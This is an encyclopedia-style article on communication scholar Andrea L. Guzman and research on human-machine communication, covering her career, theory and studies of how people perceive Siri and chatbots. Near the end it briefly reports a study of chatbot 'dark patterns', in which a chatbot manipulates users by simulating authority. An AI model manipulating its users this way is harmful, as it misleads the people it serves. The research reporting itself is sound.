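# Andrea L. Guzman and the study of human-machine communication

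## Career: from newspaper reporting to research on talking machines

Andrea L. Guzman is an associate professor of communication at Northern Illinois University in DeKalb and a former newspaper journalist. She studies how people understand and talk with machines such as voice assistants, chatbots and software that writes news. She has helped make this a recognised area of communication research.

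Human-machine communication (HMC) is the study of how meaning arises between people and machines that act as communicators by sending or receiving messages. When a person asks Apple's Siri for tomorrow's weather and Siri answers, the person has exchanged messages with the software itself. HMC researchers study how the person interprets both the exchange and Siri.

When two people talk on the phone, the phone is only the channel between them. When someone talks to Siri, a voice assistant that takes spoken requests and answers in a synthetic voice, there is no person at the other end. DIID's *Colloquium with Andrea L. Guzmann*, a Düsseldorf research institute's account of a talk she gave there in November 2025, says that people communicate through conventional media but with a chatbot. The field also covers machines that people never address directly. In automated journalism, for example, software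 writes news stories from data, and people read those stories without ever typing a word to the software.

### Science, newspapers and a return to university

Guzman started her undergraduate studies planning to do research in oncology or epidemiology, she recalls in *Andrea Guzman*, a Northern Illinois University question-and-answer profile that seems to date from the Covid pandemic. She was fascinated by biology but not by laboratory work. She also considered teaching high school mathematics or science and took extra mathematics classes, but gave up that idea too. She had always liked public speaking, so she tried a few communication courses and made the subject her final major. She has a B.A. in communication with an emphasis in journalism from Truman State University.

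Guzman then worked for several years as a newspaper journalist. She does not name the papers in the profile, but according to her website, her journalism won awards. She next went to NIU for a master's degree in communication studies to update her professional skills. There she had the chance to teach and do research, and members of the department encouraged her to pursue a doctorate, which she earned in communication at the University of Illinois at Chicago. She gives that encouragement as one of the main reasons she later returned to NIU to work.

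She does not explain in that account how she settled on talking machines, but the dates help explain it. ZeMKI's *The Collective Consequences of AI Across Media Industries* (2025), the announcement of a lecture she gave at a German research centre, credits her with nearly two decades as an educator, which puts her first teaching in the later 2000s. Apple released Siri on its phones in October 2011, so she was already in academic life by then, and four years from finishing her doctorate. Siri was an early subject of her research, and she had written a paper on it by 2013.

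Her first journal articles were about news coverage. The publication list on Guzman's website begins in 2014 with an article on how the press framed the music-sharing service Napster, written with Steve Jones, a professor of communication at the Chicago university. The next is a study of how Fox News and CNN portrayed the protesters, President Mubarak and the Muslim Brotherhood during the Egyptian revolution of 2011. Both articles are about how news organisations shape the public's understanding of a subject, a natural interest for a former reporter. Her departmental page at Northern Illinois University, *Andrea L. Guzman*, still lists the media framing of technology, the subject of the Napster article, as one of her specialties.

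For her dissertation, Guzman turned from studying the press to studying talking machines. In *Research on voice assistants and/or voice interaction tech*, a message to the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers, she gives its title as "Imagining the voice in the machine: The ontology of digital social agents" and its year as 2015. Ontology here means the question of what kind of thing something is. A "digital social agent" such as Siri has a name, a voice and a manner, but no body or life outside the device. Guzman interviewed people who used such software to learn what they thought it was. In the NIU profile, she says she is interested in how people make sense of Siri as a "communicative other".

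### Posts and fellowships since 2015

Guzman joined the NIU faculty in 2015, the same year as her dissertation, and has worked there since. She was an associate professor by 2023, when SAGE published *The SAGE Handbook of Human-Machine Communication*, which she edited with Rhonda McEwen and Jones. According to the editors' biographies on the handbook's page at the bookseller Abbey's, she is co-director of a Human-Machine Communication Lab at NIU and was the first chair of the HMC interest group in the International Communication Association, a scholarly society.

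Her early support came mostly from journalism and media bodies. She was a 2017 fellow of the Lillian Lodge Kopenhaver Center for the Advancement of Women in Communication. At about the same time, according to an older biography on the site 71north, the newspaper division of the main American association of journalism educators gave her a grant to study automated journalism. Her publications reflect this support. Before 2019, her work on machines is mainly about Siri and other assistants, apart from a 2016 article on industrial machines that do not speak. From 2019, much of it is about news-writing software, often in articles with the journalism scholar Seth Lewis, and from 2024 much of it is about generative AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Andrea L. Guzman* lists a second, lesser affiliation there as a faculty associate.

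In November 2025 she was a visiting fellow at the University of Bremen's Center for Media, Communication and Information Research (ZeMKI). The centre chose five fellows from more than 150 applications, each to spend four weeks working with at least two of its laboratories (ZeMKI, 2025). ZeMKI (2025) listed her subject as "AI ecosystems" and the way communicative AI is becoming part of everyday life. Communicative AI is AI built to exchange messages with people or to produce messages for them, such as Siri, ChatGPT or a program that drafts match reports. One of her three hosts, Andreas Hepp, had edited a journal issue on HMC with her the year before.

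Guzman gave a public lecture on media work at the Bremen press club. Generative AI can now take over parts of communication that earlier technology left to people, and scholars have mostly studied the results separately in journalism, advertising and public relations. Guzman argued that this research is valuable, but that scholars must also examine how the changes affect these industries together. Her argument builds on a 2024 article she wrote with Lewis. According to the abstract, the lecture proposes some shared effects as a starting point for research but does not report measured effects on any of the three industries.

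A week later she spoke in Düsseldorf on "Meeting the Challenge of Communicative AI". DIID reports that she discussed what happens when scholars think of AI as a communicative actor, and what machines are and what they should do in relation to people. The discussion afterwards turned to a German project on how people perceive their exchanges with large language models and whether these change their attitudes.

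Guzman also belongs to the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a Swiss-based policy body that assembles researchers to assess evidence on matters such as disinformation and AI bias. IPIE's *Andrea L. Guzman* lists her, without a joining date, as a member of its Scientific Panel on AI and Economic Inclusion. The panel dates from February 2025. IPIE's *World Leaders Must Deliver on Global Transparency Standards at Paris AI Summit* (2025) announced that it would launch at that month's summit under Jen Schradie, a digital sociologist at Sciences Po in Paris. Its task is to summarise research on how AI affects people's access to markets, services and rights, and to explore ways of preventing discrimination by gender, race and class in employment, banking and housing. According to IPIE's *Our Scientific Panels*, such panels can commission syntheses of existing research for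 expert readers and technical reports on narrower questions.

In the same press release, Schradie and IPIE's president, Philip Howard, make strong statements on regulation, including a demand for global audits of AI systems. Guzman's membership is not a reason to attribute those statements to her.

### The book on voice assistants

As of late 2025, her largest unfinished project appears to be a book on voice assistants for Polity Press with Miriam Sweeney, a scholar at the University of Alabama who studies interface design through race, gender and sexuality. Sweeney, IPIE, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and ZeMKI's own page for the Bremen lecture all describe Guzman as a co-author. ZeMKI's notice of the fellowship instead calls the book "co-edited", which would make it a collection of other people's chapters, but this is almost certainly a mistake.

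Sweeney had announced the contract by March 2024, with *Voice Assistants* as a provisional title. The plan is broad, and more political than most of Guzman's earlier work. It begins with the data infrastructure that assistants depend on and help sustain, then turns to how they are designed and marketed as domestic helpers and carers, and to the ideas about gender, race and class built into them. It also covers privacy, data collection inside and outside the home, and how people might resist "surveillance capitalism", the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour. In November 2025 ZeMKI still described the book as forthcoming.

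### What the profiles can establish

Most of these facts come from pages published by universities, research centres and Guzman herself. They are good evidence for posts, degrees and dates, which an employer knows and has little reason to get wrong, although the "co-edited" book shows that they can contain errors. They are much weaker evidence of influence, because host institutions benefit from their guests' standing and commonly print biographies that the guests have supplied. IPIE and ZeMKI both call her "fundamental in formalizing" HMC research, but their sentences are nearly identical and so do not count as two independent judgements.

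Her website, IPIE and DIID also report that Stanford and Elsevier ranked her in the top 2% of scientists in communication and media studies in 2023 and 2024. John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues compile the ranking from citation data in Scopus, Elsevier's database of scholarly publications. They give each researcher a composite score based on six measures, including total citations, citations to papers on which the researcher is the sole or first author, and the h-index (the largest number *h* such that the researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each). They list researchers in the top 100,000 across all of science or the top 2% of a subfield. One table covers whole careers and another a single recent year, and the profiles do not specify which includes Guzman.

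Although the lists include more than 200,000 names, a place on them means that other scholars cite Guzman far more than they cite most people in her subfield. That is a real sign that her work is read, especially since her subject barely had a name when she began. But scholars may cite a work to agree with it, to criticize it or simply out of courtesy, and the score counts all these citations equally. It also doesn't distinguish a scholar who started a line of research from one who wrote its most convenient summary.

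### Teaching about AI

Guzman mostly speaks publicly about AI as a teacher. In the NIU profile, she says that the media heavily influence how people understand AI and robots, and that much of her teaching consists of getting students past the resulting "myths." She presents this as the aim of a course, and the profile gives no evidence for her claim about the media. Her own studies of Siri's press coverage and of its users bear on the question of whether news and advertising shape what people believe about a machine.

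She also wants students to see technology as "more than a tool made of physical pieces". In her view, people construct it socially through how they talk about it and use it, and it affects them in turn. By this account, a voice assistant is partly microphones and code and partly what its makers, its users and the press have agreed to treat it as. An engineer could accept all of this and still call Siri a tool. The claim matters only if people's ideas about a machine change how they deal with it, which can be tested.

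As an honors fellow in 2020–2021, Guzman taught a seminar on AI, robots and media. She has since developed courses on AI and communication with David Gunkel, who chairs her department. The two sometimes bring in NAO, a small programmable humanoid robot that responds to spoken commands. Guzman told Northern Now, an NIU publication, that the robot helps students see how communicating with a machine resembles communicating with a person and how it differs. It also gives them a live example of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to things that are not human.

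Students in these classes learn to write prompts, which she regards as a skill employers increasingly want, and to use generative AI for text, video and audio. They also study privacy, surveillance and how biases in human data can produce biased results. She takes a moderate position on AI, saying that "we can't ignore it" and that it "can be effective and ethical" if people design it thoughtfully and use it with care. She wants graduates to be "good stewards of AI" who use it to help people rather than replace them. This comes close to describing AI as a tool, which is slightly at odds with her insistence that technology is more than a tool.

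## Her theoretical argument: machines as communicators

In the textbook model of communication, which Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver published in 1949, a source creates a message, which travels as a signal along a channel to a receiver, who decodes it. A phone call fits this model easily, but a question to Siri does not, because software works out what the speaker wants and composes the reply. The model has no obvious place for that software, which is not a person but does more than carry a person's words.

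Guzman and Lewis (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Communication*, trace this gap to the history of their discipline. Research on AI and research on communication developed separately for more than seventy years. Early communication theorists deliberately defined people as the communicators and technology as the medium, and textbooks still do. When computers spread, scholars kept these roles in a new field, computer-mediated communication, which studies how people interact through digital devices. David Gunkel, once Guzman's master's thesis adviser, had made this criticism in 2012, and she and Lewis draw heavily on his work.

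They object to theories that treat machines only as channels. They propose treating a machine as a communicator when it does what a communicator does.

### What a mute machine can tell a worker

In *The Messages of Mute Machines*, Guzman (2016) applies the idea to factory machines that do not talk, where it is harder to accept. A mechanical guide limits how a worker can move, and a production line's fixed speed sets the pace of work. Guzman counts both constraints as messages. She borrows from cybernetics, a theory of control that engineers and mathematicians developed around the Second World War, in which anything that processes information can communicate.

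She finds that definition too narrow because it leaves out what the exchange means to the worker. So she separates a message's manifest content, its surface meaning, from its latent content, the underlying cultural meaning. A moving assembly line's manifest message is to work at a certain speed, and its latent message is that the worker is not in control. Operators who supervise automated plants receive the opposite latent message. Guzman did no fieldwork for this argument and relies on older studies of factory workers. In those studies, people on automated assembly lines felt more powerless, and some described a breakdown as a spell of freedom, while the operators felt in control when production ran smoothly.

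In Guzman's account, only humans can form intentions, and machines have a lesser kind of agency. She also argues that a machine can be a communicator and a channel at once. A fast production line directs the worker, but the managers who chose its speed also exert their power through it. She had earlier reached the same conclusion about Siri.

The essay helps explain why she speaks of machines. She argues that in communication research "technology" had come to mean information and communication technologies such as phones and computers, so the word implied a channel. "Machine" also covers factory robots, and it was already part of the term "human-machine communication", a concept that is by her estimate more than half a century old. She does not use the words strictly, and her article with Lewis often uses them interchangeably.

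This idea is so broad that its limits are hard to see. If a guide rail sends a message by limiting movement, so does a speed bump. The article with Lewis is narrower and concentrates on technologies designed to act as communicators, which would exclude the speed bump and probably most of the equipment in the factory.

### One definition for people and machines

In *Human-Machine Communication*, the edited volume that set out the field, Guzman (2018) recalls that Siri's release first drew her to the subject. She writes that scholars at first resisted the idea of machines as communicators, and that talking products made the case for it easier to explain. Her introduction defines the field's subject as "the creation of meaning among humans and machines". She draws on James Carey, an American theorist who held that people create their shared reality by communicating and thought communication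 scholars had paid too much attention to the transmission of information.

Guzman also argues that "communication" should mean the same thing whether the other party is a person or a machine, because otherwise the two kinds of study could not belong to one discipline. In *Communicating through or communicating with*, Natale (2021) reviews her volume alongside a textbook by Gunkel and finds Gunkel more cautious. Gunkel fears that using human communication as the model would repeat the old mistake in AI of measuring machine intelligence against human intelligence.

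A year later, Guzman's position was somewhat closer to his. Guzman and Lewis call the comparison with human communication a necessary start, but they warn scholars not to let it set the field's permanent boundaries. They ask how to define communication now and "expect no easy answer".

### The agenda, with a worked example

The 2019 article is about communicative AI. An older car navigation system could talk, but it took a few fixed commands and did not adapt to its user, whereas Siri's reply depends on what someone has just said. Guzman and Lewis call such software a communicator because companies design it to be one and people perceive it that way. To support the second reason, they cite experiments in which people directed their messages at a computer rather than at its programmer, although they knew that a programmer had made it. Researchers use the term "source orientation" for who or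 what a person thinks they are communicating with.

The article then sorts the remaining research questions into functional, relational and metaphysical ones. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should leave a secure job for a better-paid one in another city.

The functional questions are about how a user makes sense of a chatbot as a communicator. The user might think of it as a reference book, an expert or something close to a friend, and might attribute its answers to the software, the company that sells it or the people whose writing was used to train it. The chatbot's name, voice or apparent gender could influence the user's view, which could also change over months of use. A researcher also has to decide what kind of communication this is. It resembles a private conversation between two people, but many other people are having private conversations with the same product at the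 same time. Guzman and Lewis suggest that scholars may need new categories for such cases. They also cite studies in which people behaved differently towards AI than towards other people, so a researcher who looked only for similarities would miss these differences.

The relational questions concern what the chatbot is to her and what she is in relation to it. Designers have long cast such software in human roles. ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, played a therapist, which made its user the patient. If the woman treats the chatbot as a counsellor, she becomes the client, and she may tell it things she keeps from her husband, or stop asking him. The relational questions also involve power. The chatbot is doing work a careers adviser might have done, and critical scholars whom Guzman and Lewis cite argue that automating communication can devalue the people who used to do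 it. Some of them make the same argument about assistants with female voices.

The metaphysical questions are about the categories human, machine and communication. The woman may decide that software cannot really advise her because it has never had anything to lose. Or she may conclude that advice was only ever a matter of weighing options, which also changes her idea of what people do when they advise. Researchers call such differences in kind between humans and machines ontological boundaries. Emotion and autonomy were among the boundaries that people described to Guzman (2020) in *Ontological boundaries between humans and computers and the implications for Human-Machine Communication*. Ethics and law depend on these boundaries. After a backlash against its AI agent that imitated a human voice, Google promised that the agent would identify itself.

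This research agenda sorts questions but doesn't predict what the woman will do, so no experiment could refute it. That isn't a failing in a research agenda. The headings also overlap. An assistant's gender comes up under both the functional and the relational, and Guzman and Lewis accept that all three are intertwined.

A more awkward gap is that none of the headings directly covers whether the advice was any good. Lewis and Simon (2022), in *Why Human-Machine Communication Matters for the Study of Journalism and Artificial Intelligence*, met the same problem when they applied the agenda to newsrooms, and they added a fourth, normative heading for what counts as good journalism.

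### Two neighbouring approaches

Guzman's argument relies on a body of experiments and is easily confused with them. Clifford Nass and his colleagues proposed the computers as social actors (CASA) approach in the 1990s. According to Fortunati (2021), CASA holds that people mindlessly apply some of the social rules they use with one another, such as politeness, to computers. Researchers in this tradition typically take a finding about how people treat each other, replace one person with a computer, and test whether the finding still holds. Later scholars have extended the idea to media technologies generally.

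Such experiments can show how people respond to a computer, but not what they think it is, since someone can be polite to a machine out of habit while knowing that it is a machine. Guzman and Lewis warn against reading social responses as proof that people believe technology is human. They want scholars to study people's beliefs about what machines are, along with matters of power that a politeness experiment would not measure. CASA supports their premise that people treat machines as communicators, but it does not establish whether the result should be called communication.

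*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) covers a different subject, AI that alters or writes messages between people. With Gmail's smart replies, for example, software suggests a few short answers to an email, the user picks one, and the recipient gets it as the user's own. Hancock and colleagues leave out Siri and Alexa because neither represents another individual.

The woman with the job offer could use the chatbot as both communicator and mediator in one sitting. When she asks for advice, she is communicating with it, and when she has it draft her resignation letter, it is mediating her message to her boss. Sundar and Lee (2022), in *Rethinking Communication in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, treat these as two roles that AI can fill.

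Even software that mediates between people may be more than a channel. Hancock and colleagues mention an early study of people who worked together on a task through text messages. When the conversation went badly, participants held their partners significantly less responsible if it had included smart replies. They apparently placed some of the blame on the software.

### News without a reporter

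Lewis, Guzman and Schmidt (2019) applied the argument to journalism. They argue that when a program turns a company's quarterly figures into a news story, it is the source of the message, not just a channel for it. Many earlier studies had tested whether readers found such stories as credible as a reporter's. If the program is a communicator, researchers also have to ask who or what wrote the story and what kind of relationship a reader can have with that writer.

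Automated news doesn't fit well with the idea of communicating "with" a machine. Someone who reads an automated earnings report sends the software nothing and may not know that it exists. Guzman and Lewis include news software by saying that the output of communicative AI can depend on either the messages exchanged or the data that goes into the program. But this weakens the contrast with older technology, because a stock ticker also depends on incoming data. In Lewis and Simon's view, machines still mediate far more often than they communicate.

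News-writing programs of that period mostly filled in templates with structured data such as sports results. Generative AI can write about almost anything. Guzman and Lewis returned to the subject in 2024 with the article behind her Bremen lecture. *The AI turn in journalism* cites that article on the danger that humanlike content, produced at scale, poses to some of journalism's core creative work. In the lecture, she called for studying the media industries together, and a hypothetical case supports this approach. If one model drafts a company's press release, another condenses it for a news site and a third writes the advertisement beside it, a study of the newsroom alone will miss most of what the machines did.

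When Guzman spoke in Düsseldorf in November 2025, chatbots had become routine, but her questions had hardly changed. According to DIID's account, the lecture covered how communication with machines works, how it fits into social life and how people understand the relationship between human and machine. These are, respectively, the functional, relational and metaphysical questions from 2019. The account describes the exchange as communication because meaning arises between the human and the machine.

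### Does a communicator have to understand?

The whole argument depends on that reason. An obvious objection is that the machine may not mean anything by what it writes. Elena Esposito, a sociologist at the universities of Bologna and Bielefeld, replies in *Answer engines and other communication partners* (2026) that it does not have to. Like Guzman, she distinguishes communicating "through" a machine from communicating "with" one. People communicate through Google Search, which leads them to pages that other people wrote, and with ChatGPT, which composes an answer that perhaps nobody had put in that form before.

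Esposito then sets aside the dispute over whether the model understands, which she considers insoluble for now because nobody can say what understanding is. She argues that a chatbot can manage without understanding by drawing on the intelligence of the people who wrote its training texts and the users who write its prompts. Companies add more human guidance when they adjust the model to people's preferences. She also uses this account to explain why chatbots make things up. In her view, they have to respond even when the data or the prompt is inadequate, and without understanding they cannot tell that they have gone wrong. This is too strong, since chatbots do sometimes decline to answer, and people who understand a subject also make confident mistakes.

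For Esposito, the answer becomes meaningful to the user, though the machine understands none of it. Guzman's other work supports a weak reading of her phrase "among humans and machines", in which the machine need not contribute any meaning of its own. She has warned against overstating the agency of algorithms relative to that of people, and in 2022 she and Natale edited a themed journal issue, *Reclaiming the Human in Machine Cultures*, to reaffirm the central place of humans in exchanges with machines. On this reading, the chatbot's answer shapes what the woman comes to think about the job even if the chatbot means nothing by it, so Guzman and Esposito hardly disagree.

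The weaker reading has a problem that Natale had already pointed out. If people supply the meaning, they also help decide what counts as a communicator, and they have given personalities to many things besides computers. The best-known book in the CASA tradition dealt with television sets too. He adds that it was already hard to separate the human operators from the equipment in the telegraph and telephone networks. He suggests widening the idea of a medium to cover more than a channel, which would make Siri look less like a break with the past.

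He is right that the history is longer than talk of "new" technology implies, but Siri answers the question a user asks it, which a television set does not do when a viewer shouts at it. Whether a machine's reply depends on the message it receives seems to be the best ground for treating it as a communicator, better than the designer's purpose or the user's impression. This test would include the chatbot but exclude the automated earnings report, at least from the reader's side, and Guzman would presumably not accept that exclusion.

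### Machines that make meaning, and designers in the conversation

Banks and de Graaf (2020), in *Toward an Agent-Agnostic Transmission Model*, take a bolder way out. They keep the model of source, channel and receiver but drop every assumption about who fills which place. Whatever performs the function holds the role, and they propose agency, interactivity and influence as criteria that people and machines could both meet. Their model works in the other direction too. A person who memorises a licence plate in order to tell the police is acting as a channel. (Guzman's factory essay has a similar case, an engineering handbook that describes the human operator as a channel for information.)

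Banks and de Graaf also define meaning-making so that a machine can do it. A system makes meaning when it responds to a signal from its surroundings, extracts information from it and assigns that information some value. This definition covers chatbots, but arguably it also covers thermostats. They say that machine-made meaning may differ from human meaning without being lesser, but a sceptic would want them to show this. Their choice of model also fits oddly with Guzman's essay, in which she faulted cybernetics for reducing communication to sending and receiving information.

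Edwards and Etzrodt (2025) propose the Act–Mean–Relate paradigm in *Being and becoming in human–machine communication*. They argue that a machine can take part in communication through its capacity to act, to signify and to enter into relations. Like Esposito, they focus on the symbols and the relationship, including the work people do to make a machine intelligible, rather than on what goes on inside the machine. Their proposal is more clearly a change of question than an answer to the sceptic.

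Their most useful addition to Guzman's scheme may be treating design as a third party to the exchange. When the woman asks about the job, the chatbot's warm tone and readiness to agree with her depend a good deal on the company that trained it, and they can sway her without her noticing. In 2016 Guzman recognized the role of the managers behind the moving line, but the later contrast between talking through a machine and talking with one makes people like them easier to forget.

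## What her studies of news coverage and users found

Guzman has studied people's ideas about machines through the news stories that introduced Siri to Americans and through interviews with members of the public.

### How the press introduced Siri

Apple announced Siri on 4 October 2011 and released it ten days later. For *Making Machines Safe for Humans* (Guzman, 2013), she read the Siri coverage on three American news sites from the start of that month until the first run of stories ended. She found 53 stories: 23 from The New York Times, 18 from CNN and 12 from ABC News. She used discourse analysis, a close reading for wording and context. She read the stories several times and noted what reporters called Siri and how they described talking to it.

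Reporters presented Siri as science fiction come true. Some compared it, often jokingly, with HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They also portrayed it as a friendly woman, enjoying its humour and calling it "she" as well as "it" because it had a female voice in the United States. Finally, they portrayed it as a servant. Apple called Siri an "intelligent personal assistant", but the three dozen or more terms that Guzman collected include "voice-activated servant" and "voice-commanded minion". Reporters usually described people as giving Siri commands rather than having conversations with it.

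Guzman argues that describing Siri as both a woman and a servant made it "safe". A machine that talks and seems to think might frighten people, but American culture treats women as less threatening than men, and a servant does what it is told.

She then asks whether users really are in control. James Carey and John Quirk described a "rhetoric of the electronic sublime", a habit of expecting electrical technology to fulfil people's hopes. They thought this expectation was false, because people come to depend more on the machines and on the powerful institutions that make and promote them. Guzman makes the same argument about Siri. A man who tells Siri to text his partner controls that message, but each time he uses Siri he becomes a little more dependent on the machine.

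The 53 stories are good evidence of how these reporters wrote about Siri, but not of how much control users had, and for that Guzman relies on Carey and Quirk. Her own description of Siri gave a more specific reason to doubt users' control. Siri learned from all its users collectively, so people who gave it orders were also helping to improve Apple's product. Her explanation of the female voice is plausible but untested. Stories from a country where Siri launched with a male voice would have made a useful comparison.

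She also did not study readers, so the study cannot support her later remark about the media's heavy influence on how people understand AI.

### Who people think they are talking to

Guzman's dissertation interviews seem to be the basis of *Voices in and of the machine* (Guzman, 2019), her study of source orientation among people who use assistants such as Siri. The voice-assistant project had 64 participants.

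The users thought they were talking to technology, not a person, but they differed over which piece of technology it was. Some thought the voice was the phone's own, while others thought it belonged to an assistant that was in the phone but separate from it.

Guzman's interview findings partly agree with the CASA finding that people treat the computer, not its programmer, as the source. In two experiments published in 2000, S. Shyam Sundar and Clifford Nass had all participants use a computer, but told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with a programmer or another person. Participants responded differently when they believed a human was involved. Guzman's interviews suggest that people may see "the computer" as either the device or a separate assistant. If Siri gives a wrong answer, someone who hears the phone talking may think less of the phone,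 while someone who hears a separate assistant may blame only the assistant.

Her use of interviews broke more sharply with CASA than her result did. CASA researchers hold that social responses to computers are automatic, so people cannot report them accurately and an experimenter has to observe what they do. If that is right, an interview is a poor way to find out whether people are unthinkingly polite to Siri, but it can still show what they think Siri is. But an interviewer may ask about something the user has never considered, and get an opinion formed on the spot.

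A researcher in the Netherlands ran into this problem when she studied source orientation with 24 people in November 2019. Each person used two of nine customer-service chatbots, and the interviewer avoided calling them chatbots. Two of the women, aged 67 and 78, thought a human had answered them. The older one had used Wout, the police's chatbot for reporting noise, and said she had been talking to "Police officer Wout". She began to doubt this only when the interviewer pressed her, and would probably have kept believing it if she had used the chatbot at home.

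The other 22 decided that the answers were automated, though some hesitated first. They described the source as a robot or digital assistant, as algorithms, or as a computer or server. They could tell most often from the speed of the replies, but also from stock phrases and answers that missed the question. Some chatbots introduced themselves as chatbots, but several people noticed this only after the interviewer asked.

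So there are other possibilities besides the phone and the assistant inside it. Siri speaks from a device its owner knows is a machine, whereas a chat window on a company's website could have an employee at the other end. The Dutch interviews also show that the way people talk about a chatbot can differ from what they believe about it. One man kept calling a chatbot "Nina", and when the interviewer asked about this, he said that Nina was a computer and that computers could have names too.

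Some interviewees denied that they had been communicating. A 74-year-old woman said that a conversation takes place between humans and that her exchange with the software was "purely automated". Guzman calls such software a communicator partly because people perceive it as one, but these interviewees did not, even though it had just answered their questions.

### What people say separates them from computers

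Guzman's 2020 study of ontological boundaries has the fullest data of the three. She combined 46 interviews from the project on voice assistants with 27 from a project she began in 2018 on news-writing software. She had approached people in libraries, transit stations and other public places in one large Midwestern city. In each of these interviews she asked, "What is the difference between humans and computers?" She left out 20 other participants because some interviews had not covered the subject.

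She first labelled each answer in the participant's own words and then grouped similar answers. The names in the table are aliases.

| Difference | Share of the 73 participants | One participant's version |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 44% | Eleanor: computers store and find information but can't ask whether it makes sense |
| Emotion | 44% | Rachel: only people feel compassion and empathy |
| Autonomy | 26% | Dolores: a computer has to be told everything and can't decide to try something else |
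| Origin | 18% | Jeremy: humans make computers |
| Tool against tool user | 14% | Niel: people develop computers to serve them |
| Human flaws | 12% | Trisha: people make more mistakes and are less efficient |

The shares add up to 158% because more than half of the participants named at least two differences. Participants often used one difference to explain another. Janet, for example, said that computers have no emotions because humans program them, basing a claim about emotion on claims about origin and autonomy.

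People who saw the same difference between humans and computers sometimes drew opposite conclusions from it. Fatimah thought that people must be smarter than computers because they build them. Brenda also noted that people make computers, but thought computers might go further because they never get tired. Amy trusted machines with hard decisions because they have no emotions to interfere. Devon distrusted them for the same reason, and gave the example of King Solomon's proposal to cut a baby in half. Devon said a computer might take that as a solution, while a person would be horrified.

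Most of these boundaries were already familiar from writing on AI. The one about human flaws was new to Guzman, and the people who drew it thought machines were better than humans in this respect. Jaheim said that computers could be more honest than people, who cut corners. The finding is interesting but comes from only about nine of the 73 people (12%).

Guzman also wanted to know whether these beliefs affected what people did. Nicki, who used Siri often, thought computers knew more than people and made fewer errors. She sometimes asked Siri instead of a person, and she might check a person's answer with Siri. Curtis, who taught, would go to a computer for some things, but for how to teach a lesson he wanted a teacher with 20 years' experience, because he thought a computer only gives what it has been told to give. Dolores did not use Siri because she thought computers were not smart enough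 to hold a conversation.

These accounts are plausible, but they can't show that the belief caused the behaviour. Nicki may have come to think computers knowledgeable because Siri had so often answered her well. Rosa's beliefs do seem to have followed her experience. She had told Siri jokes and heard it respond, and she said that it was "kind of like bridging the line" between technology and human emotions. Guzman also based this part of her findings on cases where people's behaviour matched what they had said about humans and computers. She does not report how many people behaved inconsistently with what they had said, so readers can't tell how closely beliefs and behaviour usually match.

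The percentages also don't show how common each view is among Americans, because Guzman chose participants for their use of technology, their news habits and their backgrounds, not at random. About two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, and two-thirds lived in a city. She says that the figures give only a general sense of prevalence and that readers should keep the sample in mind. The interviews do show that people hold these views, along with their reasoning, which a survey with fixed answers would not have recorded.

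Guzman goes further and concludes that the boundaries are "becoming increasingly blurred" as machines imitate human traits such as emotion. But her study can't show a change over time, because she interviewed each person once and merged the older and newer interviews instead of comparing them. Showing a trend would require asking the same question year after year. Rosa's account does show that Siri could unsettle one user's idea of what machines are like.

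### The same questions about ChatGPT

Guzman's interviews and the Dutch ones took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The chatbots that missed the question and repeated stock phrases were easier to recognise as machines than current ones. Dolores's claim that a computer can't try something else when its first attempt fails is also out of date. Several groups have since asked similar questions about newer chatbots, but none repeated Guzman's studies exactly, so their results are only roughly comparable with hers.

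Her main point about source orientation holds. People who all know that they are using software can still have different sources in mind. The newer research pays more attention to the company behind the software. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025), users of ChatGPT and Gemini understood the chatbot's role in four different ways, including as a medium and as a representation of its parent company. Four people saw Gemini as a key player in its own right and did not extend their trust in Google to it. One of them thought that Google and Gemini handled users' data under different rules. Their distinction between Google and Gemini resembles the one between a phone and the assistant inside it.

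Jonas, Greussing and Taddicken (2025), in *Disentangling (hybrid) trustworthiness of communicative generative AI as intermediary for science-related information*, interviewed people about getting scientific information from systems like ChatGPT. They found that people's judgements of trustworthiness can extend beyond the system itself to the developers and organisations behind it.

People may be more likely to think of the company when they notice something wrong. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) studies "dark patterns", design features that manipulate users. In a scenario where the chatbot simulated authority, 22 participants held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user. When participants missed a manipulation or thought it normal, they more often held the model or users responsible. Blaming a company is different from feeling that one is talking to it, but the result suggests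 that a person's idea of the source can change during a single conversation, and one interview question would not detect that change.

Emotion has lasted best as a boundary between humans and machines. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants described chatbots' empathy as programmed, and most thought that a chatbot could not really care because it had no feelings. Andrew had told Guzman much the same about the "pseudo-empathy" of earlier technology. But this belief may now affect people differently. Rachel preferred talking to people because computers have no feelings, whereas a participant in the newer study said that users could know the empathy was simulated and still find it comforting.

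Heavy users combine the two attitudes. For *Digital Companionship* (2025), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 202 people and interviewed 30 who spent a lot of time with ChatGPT or with Replika, a chatbot marketed as a companion. Participants formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. They also liked some of the ways chatbots differ from people, such as their constant availability and endless tolerance. This is similar to Brenda's remark that computers never get tired.

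Other people are now unsure about the boundary itself. The users in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) alternated between treating their AI companion as a partner and as "just a machine". One asked whether people in such relationships fall in love with the AI or with themselves. Rosa had enjoyed her exchanges with Siri, though she found them "kind of weird", and she had much less at stake than these users.

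People also still treat autonomy as a boundary between humans and machines. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, about 31% of participants attributed control to the humans behind the AI, and 30% said that chatbots lack emotion. Most described chatbots in mechanical terms, but on average participants credited chatbots with a moderate amount of agency.

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, gives some idea of how views have changed. The researchers asked roughly 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like ...". Over twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, they collected 11,790 usable metaphors from a sample that closely matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. To score how human each metaphor made AI sound, they used a language model to estimate whether "he" or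 "she" would fit better than "it". "AI is a teacher" scores as human because "he is a teacher" is likelier than "it is a teacher". By this measure, human-likeness rose by 34%.

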